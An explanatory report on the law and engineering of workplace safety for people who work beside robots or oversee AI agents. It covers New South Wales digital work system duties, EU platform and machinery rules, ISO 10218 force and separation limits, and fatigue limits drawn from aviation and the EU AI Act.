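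Even if section 21A does apply to Ruth, its list covers only some of the risks in her job. Too many requests would count as an excessive workload, and a screen that tracked her response times might involve unreasonable metrics. But reviewing thirty faultless transcripts is monotonous rather than excessive work, and the list does not mention monotony, blame for an agent's mistake, or disturbing material. The section's opening words cover any risk from the allocation of work, so the duty is not limited to the list, but employers who use the list as a checklist will tend to overlook risks outside its four items.

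Section 19(3)(c1) avoids these difficulties because it depends only on whether the business's use of a digital work system puts workers at risk. Ruth's employer uses AI agents, and the strain of watching them comes from that use. The same is true of the developer's employer. This is the provision that matters for most overseers, and SafeWork NSW calls it a clarification. An overseer outside section 21A therefore has much the same protection as before, but the overseer's employer does not have to ask the questions that Omar's employer must ask.

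### Who may look inside the system

The fiercest dispute over the Act is about union officials. The New South Wales Industrial Relations Commission can give an official a permit to enter workplaces on safety grounds. Permit holders who suspect a breach of the safety statute may already inspect any "work system, plant, substance, structure or other thing" relevant to the suspected breach, and SafeWork NSW says that this includes a digital work system. The Act also lets them require the business to give "reasonable assistance" in accessing and inspecting the digital work system.

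A permit holder who enters Omar's warehouse today is allowed to look at the robots and the screens, but will learn almost nothing about why the shelves come so fast. With assistance, the permit holder could ask someone to log in, show the setting for the interval between shelves, and produce the record of when it changed. The guidelines will presumably settle how much of this is reasonable.

Employers worry that the official might also see confidential information. Ruth's transcripts contain customers' names and addresses, and the settings of a warehouse system may be a trade secret of the company that sold it. Employers also fear that a union in the middle of a pay dispute will use a safety complaint to get into the workplace. Writing for the employer body Business NSW in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, Greenwood (2026) counts the wider right of entry among the law's main changes. Ashurst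 tells clients to check carefully that any entry notice complies with the Act.

Parliament addressed some of these concerns. The permit holder must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow guidelines from SafeWork NSW, which must consult the public before making them. The power covers only systems relevant to a suspected breach, so it does not allow a general search. The Commission can deal with disputes about an entry.

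The 48-hour notice period has a drawback for unions, because it gives a manager time to change a software setting before the official arrives. The change can take seconds, and it is harder to spot than an unguarded saw. How much this matters depends on whether the system keeps a history of its settings and whether the official knows to ask for it. The business can also assist only with what it has, and no guideline can change that. If the vendor keeps the routing rules on its own servers and does not explain them, Ruth's employer may assist fully and still be unable to say why four requests reached her in the same minute.

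### The European rule for platform workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets a stricter duty for a narrower group, people who work through digital labour platforms such as apps that assign deliveries to couriers. Article 12 requires a platform to evaluate the risks that its automated monitoring and decision-making systems pose to workers' safety and health, including accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic risks. The platform must also assess whether the systems' safeguards suit those risks and introduce preventive measures. It may not use the systems in any way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or otherwise endangers their physical or mental health.

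That last rule is a prohibition, with no allowance for what is reasonably practicable. A New South Wales business could defend a hazardous setting by showing that the alternative was grossly expensive. Article 12 does not expressly give a platform that defence, although a court will have to decide how much pressure is undue and may consider cost when it does.

The Directive also gives workers' representatives a different way to find out how a system works. They may choose an expert to examine how a platform's systems affect workers. If the platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it pays the expert's costs, provided they are proportionate. A union official in Sydney instead gets help from the employer under investigation. The European approach seems better suited to software because the person explaining the system does not work for its owner.

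The weakness of Article 12 is its limited coverage. It protects people in an employment relationship, so a courier who remains self-employed falls outside it, although other articles on algorithmic management still apply. To reduce the number left out, the Directive presumes that someone is an employee where the facts show that a platform controls and directs their work. Ruth and Omar gain nothing from this because they are employed by a retailer, not a platform.

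Some overseers do gain from Article 10, which requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of automated decisions. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. The article is meant to protect workers such as a courier whose account an algorithm has marked for suspension. But if Ruth had the same rights as the oversight staff, her employer could not punish her for refusing refunds, and it would have to consider whether one person is enough to oversee six agents. This part of the Directive is closer to a staffing rule for human oversight than anything in the New South Wales Act.

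Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the Directive into national law, so inspectors and courts have had little time to enforce it.

### Quota laws in American warehouses

In the United States, the federal general duty covers only hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm, but some states have passed laws that directly address the pace of work. California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, covers quotas and applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. A quota is a speed or amount of work that employees must achieve within a set time to avoid discipline.

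The employer must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them and of what may happen if they miss it. It may not set a quota that prevents them from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety law. A worker who believes a quota does this can ask for the last 90 days of their own speed data. The law presumes retaliation if the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request or a complaint about a quota. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

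This approach has advantages for Omar. He doesn't need a union official or an expert, because the statute entitles him to the information himself. He also doesn't have to prove that a computer set the pace, because the statute covers quotas set by either an algorithm or a manager. The statute wouldn't cover Ruth even if she had a quota of forty approvals an hour, because she doesn't work in a warehouse.

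In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon, the largest employer in the field, about $5.9 million under the law over two warehouses in Southern California. The Commissioner counted 59,017 violations in less than five months, alleging that Amazon had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas because it judges people over time against how the rest of their site performs. The Commissioner considered this system of comparing workers with one another to be the kind of hidden quota that the legislature had meant to stop.

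The case shows that a state can enforce a duty aimed at work pace, but the fine, roughly $100 a violation, was for failing to disclose. The case did not establish that the pace was unsafe or require Amazon to slow it. Amazon's defence also shows how a precise definition leads to disputes over what it covers. A shifting target that depends on co-workers' performance can put as much pressure on workers as a fixed number, but whether it legally counts as a "quota" is open to argument.

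### Employers' objections

The New South Wales definition is so broad that employers have few ways to avoid it, and many dislike it for that reason. It sets no minimum level of automation, so a spreadsheet that fills in next week's roster counts as an algorithm, and a café that uses a scheduling app has a digital work system. Critics say that a law meant for warehouse software and gig platforms should not cover every business with a computer.

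The usual reply is that the duty depends on the risk. A roster that gives everyone reasonable shifts endangers nobody's health, so the café has nothing to fix. This is right about the duty to ensure safety but less convincing about the duty to consider the four risks, which applies before anyone knows whether a risk exists. Considering them might take the café ten minutes. It could take a large company with hundreds of programs that assign tasks much longer, and most of those programs will turn out to be harmless. A threshold like California's would spare small firms this work but exclude their workers from the duty's protection.

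Employers also object that the state acted alone. Every Australian state and territory except Victoria bases its safety statute on a national model, so that a company can run one safety system across the country. When Safe Work Australia consulted on its review of the model laws, it heard strong support for harmonisation and growing concern about differences between jurisdictions. Businesses asked for laws that are easy to understand and based on industry. The agency's consultation summary, *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026), records 118 written responses to its discussion paper, so the concern comes from more than one lobby.

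The Act partly addresses this objection. If Safe Work Australia develops model laws on substantially the same subject, the minister must review the New South Wales provisions and consider, among other things, whether the model laws give workers a higher standard of protection. Supporters can also argue that national agreement may take a long time and that other states can learn from one state's experience, though the second argument is weaker because the duties have not started.

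The differences between the states' laws may not burden companies much. If section 19(3)(c1) only restates the general duty, a company that already meets the duty in Brisbane meets it in Sydney. The additional burden comes from section 21A's list and the union power. Except on those two points, employers cannot easily argue both that existing law already covers what the new law requires and that the new law is a heavy burden. The unions' claim that the Act is a breakthrough is also harder to defend because its regulator calls part of it a clarification.

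*Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the state has strengthened enforcement of duties on psychosocial hazards while narrowing access to workers' compensation. This makes prevention more important to someone like Ruth.

### The national review

The review of the model laws appeared on October 19, 2026. According to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), it recommends a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies to address risks from surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and reduced worker control. It also recommends stronger rights of representation and consultation, better enforcement, and more protection against psychosocial hazards.

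These topics include workers' loss of control, which the New South Wales list in section 21A does not name. Omar cannot slow the shelves and Ruth cannot stop the clock, and this lack of control is much of what is wrong with their jobs. A strategy that addressed it might help them both more than a rule about excessive workloads.

The ACTU begins its statement by saying that workers "would gain" new protections from AI under the review, but the recommendation is for a strategy, which leaves governments to decide whether any protection will be legally binding. According to the ACTU, the review does not recommend that the other states copy section 21A. The ACTU also cites 222 deaths from traumatic injuries at work in 2025, the highest number since 2012. That figure is a good reason to want better enforcement in general, but it has no evident connection with algorithms.

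Other Australian proposals would regulate AI at work in different ways. An earlier federal inquiry recommended a code of practice under safety law to limit AI in the workplace, according to OHS Reps' *AI AND THE FUTURE OF WORK*, and employer groups criticised the inquiry's report. In July 2026 Victoria announced workplace surveillance laws that would restrict biometric monitoring, emotion recognition and automated decisions affecting workers' rights, according to the law firm Thomsons. That month the federal government also named workplace AI safety as a priority for a forum of government, unions and employers. The Prime Minister has also announced legislation with mandatory AI protections and a dedicated regulator, which ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* welcomes.

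A separate AI regulator could provide the technical knowledge that safety inspectors lack, or it could leave two agencies each expecting the other to deal with Ruth's queue. The regulator might also have power over the companies that build the agents. Section 21A puts its duty on the business that uses a system, and that business often cannot change how the system works.

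## The view that safety should be built into the machine

The company that makes a robot decides how hard it can push, how quickly it stops and what its sensors can detect. An employer who buys the robot has to work within those decisions. Many safety engineers therefore conclude that the law should place its main duties on the maker. A worker's attention will slip late in a shift, and an employer may neglect the floor markings in a busy December, but a robot that reliably stops before reaching anyone protects the worker in both cases. A better design also protects people in every warehouse that buys the model, while an inspector can visit only one warehouse at a time.

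European law already follows this reasoning. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (the Machinery Regulation, 2023) is based on the premise that safe design and construction, along with proper installation and maintenance, can reduce the social cost of machine accidents. It requires manufacturers to follow a short version of the hierarchy of controls, addressing risks first through design, then through guards and other protective measures, and using warnings only for the risks that remain.

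### ISO 10218, for robot makers and integrators

Most of the engineering detail is in technical standards. For industrial robots the main one is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 is for manufacturers and covers the robot itself. Part 2 is for integrators, who combine a robot with a program, a gripper and other equipment to do a particular job. ISO (2025) treats the robot alone as a partly completed machine, and explains that hazards are often unique to each installation.

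Roberta Nelson Shea, of the manufacturer Universal Robots, led the group that wrote the revision. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), she points out that many employers buy the equipment and put it together themselves, and may not realise that part 2 then applies to their work.

The biggest change is that the new edition spells out requirements that a careful reader previously had to infer. Many concern functional safety, which covers protective functions that depend on a control system working, such as a scanner that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. Part 1 used to require only a few of these functions and now requires more than 20.

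The standard also sets how reliable each function must be, on a scale from performance level a to the strictest, e. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the default in part 2 for a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger, is level d, meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The default for an emergency stop is only level c, which makes sense because an emergency stop is a backup that helps only if somebody reaches the button.

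Both parts now include cybersecurity, because an intruder who changes a robot's speed limit over a network can disable a safeguard without touching the machine. Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. It adds a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*.

Finally, the revision absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification on robots that share a workspace with people, and dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO now describes only applications as collaborative, because the danger depends on the whole job. A light arm that stops at a touch may be harmless while moving a box of paper tissues but can burn someone while carrying a hot metal bolt. An employer who buys a "cobot" gets a component with useful safety functions, but somebody still has to assess what it will do, what it will hold and who will stand beside it.

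### Limiting the force of a contact

Power and force limiting is one of two main ways to let people and moving robots share a space. It allows the robot to touch a person as long as the contact is gentle enough. ISO distinguishes contact that clamps a body part, such as a hand caught between the robot's arm and a table, from contact in which the body part can recoil. The limits are generally higher for the second kind because the contact is brief.

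The limits depend on when pressure begins to hurt. Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* describes the specification as a source of data on pain thresholds, much of which came from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adult volunteers and raised the pressure until each volunteer reported the onset of pain. For each point, ISO took the 75th percentile of the thresholds as the pressure limit. It grouped the points into body regions and added force limits from earlier research, which are much lower for the face than for the thigh.

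These are limits on pain, which normally begins well before injury. People differ, though, and some will feel pain from a contact within the limits. ISO said in 2016 that it expected the values to change. In the 2025 edition they are in an "informative" annex, which offers guidance, while the rule for keeping a distance is in a "normative" annex, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow.

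An integrator has to turn a force limit into a speed limit for the robot. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the formula:

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}$$

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and the two masses are those of the moving robot and the body part. Suppose the limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, and the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg may then travel at about 0.63 metres per second. If the moving mass doubles to 20 kg, the permitted speed falls to about 0.48 metres per second. The integrator should still measure the forces in the finished installation, and according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the new edition includes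 guidance on measuring them for the worst case.

### Keeping a distance

The other method, speed and separation monitoring, prevents contact with a moving robot altogether. Sensors track how far away the person is, and the robot slows down or stops before the gap becomes smaller than the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

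$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

In the table's example, a person approaches a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the specification's default when a system does not measure walking speed. The robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
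| $S_r$ | The robot's movement before it starts braking: 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d + Z_r$ | Uncertainty about where the person and the robot are | 0.10 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the required distance, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than the distance it travels while stopping. At half the speed with the same brakes, the robot stops in half the time and the required distance falls to about 0.79 metres, so a slower robot can work much closer to people.

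The required distance between a robot and a person is only as accurate as the measurements used to calculate it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that heat, load, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors all change how a robot reacts and stops. In its worked example, the required distance is 1.90 metres under the original assumptions but 2.86 metres under the conditions of the day, so a robot 2 metres from a person is 0.86 metres too close. An integrator who calculates the distance only once, at installation, could miss this change.

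ISO 10218 does not cover the robots that bring Omar his shelves, because they have no arm. Part 2 excludes the hazards of a mobile platform's driving, even when the platform carries an arm. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, and ISO has a working draft for other industrial mobile robots. If Omar's employer installed a robot arm beside his station to pack boxes, ISO 10218 would apply to the arm.

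### How European law makes a standard matter

ISO standards are voluntary and have legal force only where laws or regulators rely on them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets mandatory requirements in general terms. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, the machine is presumed to meet the requirements covered by that standard. A manufacturer can take another route but must show that it is equally safe.

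The Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the first published text gave January 14 and that a correction a few days later moved the date. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked to postpone the Regulation's cybersecurity rules until December 2027, but the amendment that followed in July 2026 did not do so.

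Machines already on the market before the start date can stay on sale under the old rules, so workers may work alongside them for many years. But anyone who modifies a machine or its software in a way that its maker did not foresee, and so creates a risk that needs significant new protection, must assess the machine again.

The July amendment requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028, so that manufacturers do not also have to follow an overlapping set of technical rules in the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the success of this approach will depend on what the Commission writes.

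The requirements may affect few machines at first. The British government expects relatively few to meet the threshold, according to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). To meet it, the AI must perform a safety function or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category that already requires outside assessment. AI that only optimises performance does not count, so a program that only decides how soon Omar's next shelf arrives would probably fall outside the new rules.

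### Machines that learn, and machines that cause stress

The European Union's Machinery Regulation already has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be correctable at all times. Its maker must consider hazards that could arise as its behaviour develops in intended ways. The machine must also be able to record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year, but only for a national authority that asks for proof of compliance, so this provision gives an injured worker no right to the data.

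An outside body must assess a self-evolving machine-learning component that performs a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. But the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that stopped learning before sale. Most machine-learning systems are the second kind. Under the narrower reading, a manufacturer could train a person-detector on millions of images, stop its learning before sale and avoid this route to compulsory outside assessment.

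The Regulation also requires makers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and "physical and psychological stress" to the minimum possible. This includes avoiding machine-set work rates and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Where people and machines share a space, the maker must also take account of the psychological stress that working with the machine may cause. A robot can frighten a worker without touching them, for example by swinging towards their face, even if it stops where the formula requires.

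These rules could benefit many people who oversee robots. The Regulation doesn't cover the teleoperators in Manila, who watch robots in Japan, but the maker of a similar system for Europe would have to consider how long its operators must concentrate. The rules don't help Ruth, because her chat agents are not machinery. Software can fall under the Regulation as a safety component if it ensures a safety function, but approving refunds is not a safety function.

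### How American law treats robots

OSHA has no standard for robots, so its inspectors mostly rely on two general standards. The machine-guarding standard requires employers to protect people near a machine from hazards such as moving parts and flying chips, and it allows electronic safety devices as well as physical barriers. The lockout/tagout standard requires employers to shut off a machine's power during servicing, except for minor, routine tasks during production if other measures protect the worker.

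These rules don't fit robots well. A technician who teaches an arm a new movement often needs the power on. In that case, ISO 10218 limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second and requires a hand-held switch that stops it when the technician lets go. Lockout may not apply when Omar picks up a fallen carton, because he is not servicing anything. An inspector would then have to rely on the guarding rules or the general duty clause.

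*ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports the publication of R15.06-2025, the American version of the revised ISO standard. It is also voluntary, but OSHA can use a standard like this as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. That would help Omar more than a new statute with no technical detail. The legal duty still falls on his employer, because OSHA regulates workplaces, while a robot's maker mainly faces lawsuits over defective products.

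### Robots that have to balance

Humanoid robots don't fit a basic assumption of machine safety, that a machine is safe once it has stopped and lost power. A robot arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes and stay in place, but cutting power to a humanoid may make it fall on someone nearby.

IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, concludes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when still. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained why the existing ones do not fully cover balancing robots. ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so experts are still reviewing it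 and several stages remain.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows why this is hard. The study used a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, at the edge of a humanoid's work area. Established methods can evaluate the curtain and its controller, but not the robot's own reaction. How long the humanoid takes to stop depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, each extra half-second of stopping time adds 0.8 metres to the safety distance. The humanoid can also walk towards the curtain, so the study restricted its route and speed. The safety distance is based on the longest stopping time in the study's tests, and the paper does not present it as certified.

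European makers cannot simply wait for the standard, because the Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over and has no exception for those that stay upright by balancing. If the state of the art prevents a maker from fully meeting an objective, the Regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible. ISO 25785-1 should help to clarify how close a humanoid has to come.

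### Where built-in safety falls short

An engineer can test a brake with the heaviest load it will carry and be fairly confident about lighter ones. No equivalent test exists for a vision system that has learned to recognise people from examples. It may identify thousands of people correctly and still miss a worker crouching behind a carton, and nobody can try every posture, light and background before the machine is sold.

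Standards experts usually reply that learned behaviour should be kept within fixed limits. AI can choose the robot's movements while a simpler system checks its speed and its distance from people, and stops it if necessary. The Machinery Regulation's rule about a defined movement space works this way. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) goes further and proposes building the distance rule into the robot's controller. Its method predicts the smallest gap between robot and person that could occur during braking, because the gap can shrink a good deal before the robot stops.

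This answer works well for learned movement but less well when the safety check itself depends on learned perception. A monitor can't keep a robot at the right distance from a person the sensors have missed. Employers also have a reason to want smarter sensors, because a robot that stops for every passing cart loses time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses learned systems to locate people so that a robot can move faster when nobody is close.

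Himmelsbach and colleagues propose something similar with thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 metres away in their tests. The robot would keep a smaller distance from carts than from people. But clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal, so an integrator would have to test carefully whether the cameras detect a heavily dressed worker in a cold warehouse. If the system mistook a worker for a cart, the robot could come too close, which is a worse error than that of an ordinary scanner, which treats carts as people and only wastes time.

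Work pace is a separate problem. A robot can meet every limit on force and distance and still contribute to Omar's shoulder injury, because the limits concern collisions and the injury comes from reaching. Pace can also make the distance calculation unreliable. The formula uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, but a worker who is behind on a target may run.

Supporters can point to the Machinery Regulation's instruction to avoid a machine-determined work rate. The principle is useful, but the maker may satisfy it by providing an adjustable speed, which the employer can then set too high, so the employer needs a duty as well. Even so, the maker has to build in a control that lets Omar slow the shelves himself before any employer can be told to switch it on.

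Ruth's case is harder still, because supervising AI agents has no agreed exposure limit. No standard specifies how many approvals an hour are too many, or how long a person can read faultless transcripts before their attention fails. ISO 10075, the ISO standard on mental workload, gives design principles and requirements for measurement methods, but sets no maximum for work like hers. A software company that wanted to build in a safe limit would have to invent one.

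Standards bodies could answer that the contact limits began in much the same way. ISO published them in 2016 while warning that they would change, and integrators have had limits to work from since then. A cautious first limit for overseers might be better than none. But it would be harder to set, because a volunteer can say within seconds when a probe starts to hurt, whereas exhaustion may take months to develop and depends on what the person is checking.

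Committees are also slow. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), though it dealt with machines engineers had studied for decades. Most of the group's 160 members came from industry. ISO says trade unions and other workers' representatives also had the chance to take part, and they would have at least as much to contribute on mental fatigue as on hand injuries. If a similar committee began work on AI agents today and took as long, Ruth would not have her limit until 2034.

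## The view that supervising AI should have limits on load and hours

Some researchers in occupational health and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argue that supervising AI is demanding and that employers should plan for this. Employers can shorten shifts without waiting for a design standard. Other jobs that consist of monitoring a system and intervening when needed already have legal limits, especially in aviation. For Ruth, similar limits could mean supervising fewer agents, spending shorter stretches at the screen, or both.

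Shemtob and her co-authors, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, expect people who now work independently to end up managing several AI agents. According to Management-Issues' *Human-AI interaction* (2026), Shemtob wants the demands of this supervision to be "quantified, acknowledged and built into roles", because hidden workloads could cancel out the benefit of automation. For example, if Ruth's employer counts the typing time the agents save but allows no time for reading their output, it will record a gain even if she does that reading in her lunch break.

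Shemtob's newsletter article *Working Well with AI* adds the longer-term risks that workers lose their skills and accept AI output uncritically. It describes earlier research by her co-author Advait Sarkar, in which workers who trusted AI more thought less critically, while those who trusted their own expertise thought more critically. The study did not test whether skills fade over time. If they do, Ruth could become less confident in her own judgement and more likely to approve whatever the agents propose.

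Shemtob does not propose a cap. Mitchell and colleagues come closer to one in their August 2026 paper, which recommends rotation, enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people. They argue that better explanations and interfaces will not be enough, because a tired overseer may not use them well. A compulsory break works even when the overseer's judgement has slipped.

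They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. If Ruth misses a fake $400 refund she should have refused, the employer could give her a break or move her to other work. The limit would then depend on her performance instead of a fixed number of hours. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Ruth would have good reason to fear getting a written warning instead of a break.

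### Limits on hours in aviation

The *Maximum hours* section of the Code of Federal Regulations bars American control tower staff from working more than 10 consecutive hours and requires 24 consecutive hours off in every seven days, except in an emergency. An early federal version of the limit had a limited scientific basis. Regulators adapted it from a rule for aircraft dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Supporters of limits for AI overseers similarly reason from one watchkeeping job to another.

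The rules on rest have more research behind them. After a string of near collisions on American runways, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a panel of scientists to study controllers' fatigue. The panel suggested 10 to 12 hours off before every shift, according to the FAA's (2024) directive. In response, the agency decided to require 10 hours between shifts and 12 before a midnight shift. The previous minimum was eight hours according to CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024), or nine according to FlightGlobal.

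According to AIN's *NTSB Chair Commends FAA Move Improve Controller Rest* (2024), the controllers' union objected that the FAA had not modelled the side effects. The FAA says the two sides later agreed on the same hours and added 12 hours off after a midnight shift and limits on consecutive overtime.

Even the older limits on air traffic controllers' hours were hard to keep. In the first 10 weeks of 2024, 442 shifts began after less than eight hours off, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA To Require More Rest Time for Air Traffic Controllers* (2024). Controllers were working six-day weeks because there were too few of them. An employer with only one trained overseer would face the same problem. If Ruth legally has to finish at four o'clock, someone else has to take over the queue or the agents have to stop.

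Britain's scheme for controllers' hours, from the early 1990s, also limits continuous work. A controller normally takes a 30-minute break after at most two hours of operational duty. Ruth's main problem is sustained attention, so a rule like this may suit her better than a limit on the whole shift. The scheme allows longer stretches when traffic is light, but that exception might not suit someone who reads faultless transcripts. In laboratory studies, people miss rare signals more often the longer they keep watch.

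Airline pilots have the most detailed limits. Under American rules in force since 2014, pilots flying with the minimum crew may spend no more than eight or nine hours at the controls, depending on when they report for duty. Their whole duty period is limited to between nine and 14 hours, depending on the starting time and the number of flights. They must then have 10 hours of rest, with a chance to sleep for eight. The rules treat night work as especially tiring. ALPA, the pilots' union, gives the official definition of the "window of circadian low" as a period of maximum sleepiness between 2:00 and 5:59 a.m.

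Congress ordered these rules after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the captain's wrong response to a stall warning. It concluded that fatigue probably impaired both pilots but could not determine how much it contributed to the crash. The captain had spent the night in an airline crew room and the first officer had travelled overnight across the country, so a limit on flying hours alone might not have prevented the crash. Congress acted on this accident and a large body of sleep research, without an exact threshold for when fatigue makes a pilot dangerous.

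These limits mainly protect passengers, although pilots and controllers benefit too, and that makes them harder to extend to Ruth. The FAA left cargo pilots out of the 2014 rules because it judged that the costs would exceed the benefits, even though cargo pilots get just as tired and often fly at night. Ruth's mistakes cost a retailer money, so a regulator using the same reasoning would probably leave her out as well. The case for limits is stronger for someone who supervises AI in a hospital or the robots in Omar's warehouse.

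### Limits on how many machines one person handles

The FAA also tracks how many aircraft a controller has to handle. Each sector of airspace has an alert level that depends on how long flights take to cross it. If they take six minutes on average, the standard level is 10 aircraft, which allows 36 seconds of attention for each. When forecast traffic exceeds the level, traffic managers review the sector and can delay or reroute flights. This is an alert, not a legal maximum, but it is a useful example for AI oversight because someone other than the busy controller reduces the load.

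Some rules for remote operators limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. American rules for small drones allow a remote pilot to fly only one at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver, as it does for drone light shows. The FAA was concerned that a pilot watching several aircraft would have to divide attention between them. In guidelines issued in December 2023, China's transport ministry allowed driverless taxis to operate with remote safety staff if each person was responsible for no more than three vehicles.

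The Chinese guidelines do not explain why one person can safely supervise three vehicles but not four. The safe ratio also depends on the job. A remote operator who steers a car needs to watch it constantly, while one who only occasionally advises a car about a blocked road can help many. The teleoperators in Manila look after up to 50 robots each, which need only occasional help until one gets stuck and an operator has to control it directly. A limit based on their busiest moments would be far below 50 and would leave them with nothing to do for most of the day.

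### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in employment, education and credit assessment. The Act would therefore cover a recruiter who checks an AI system's ranking of job applicants. It probably would not cover Ruth, because approving retail refunds is not on its list of high-risk uses.

Article 14 is about design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

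- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer will often be the overseer's employer.

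These articles mainly protect the job applicant. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from the system's use. That could include the recruiter's own health, but every listed measure concerns her ability to control the system. Neither article limits her hours, the number of systems she watches or the number of decisions she checks. Article 14 does have a staffing rule to prevent mistaken identifications. It requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

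The recruiter still gains something, because an employer who must give her authority to override the system can't easily treat every override as disobedience. She could also argue that "necessary support" includes enough time and a colleague to relieve her. The employer would reply that Article 26 lets it organise its own resources. A provider could settle this by stating in its instructions how many cases one person can check in an hour, since the employer has to follow them. But a provider selling its system as a way to save labour has little reason to do so.

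The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers, and concludes that it does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance on AI. A provider can warn a recruiter not to trust an AI ranking of applicants too much, but only her employer can decide whether she has 20 or 200 applications to check by noon.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys will apply from August 2, 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

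Employers have other duties in the meantime, which will continue afterwards. *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems*, a discussion paper on the Act published in April 2026 by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, stresses that complying with the Act does not by itself make the use of AI at work lawful. The 1989 Framework Directive, which requires employers to relieve monotonous work, therefore remains the recruiter's more direct protection.

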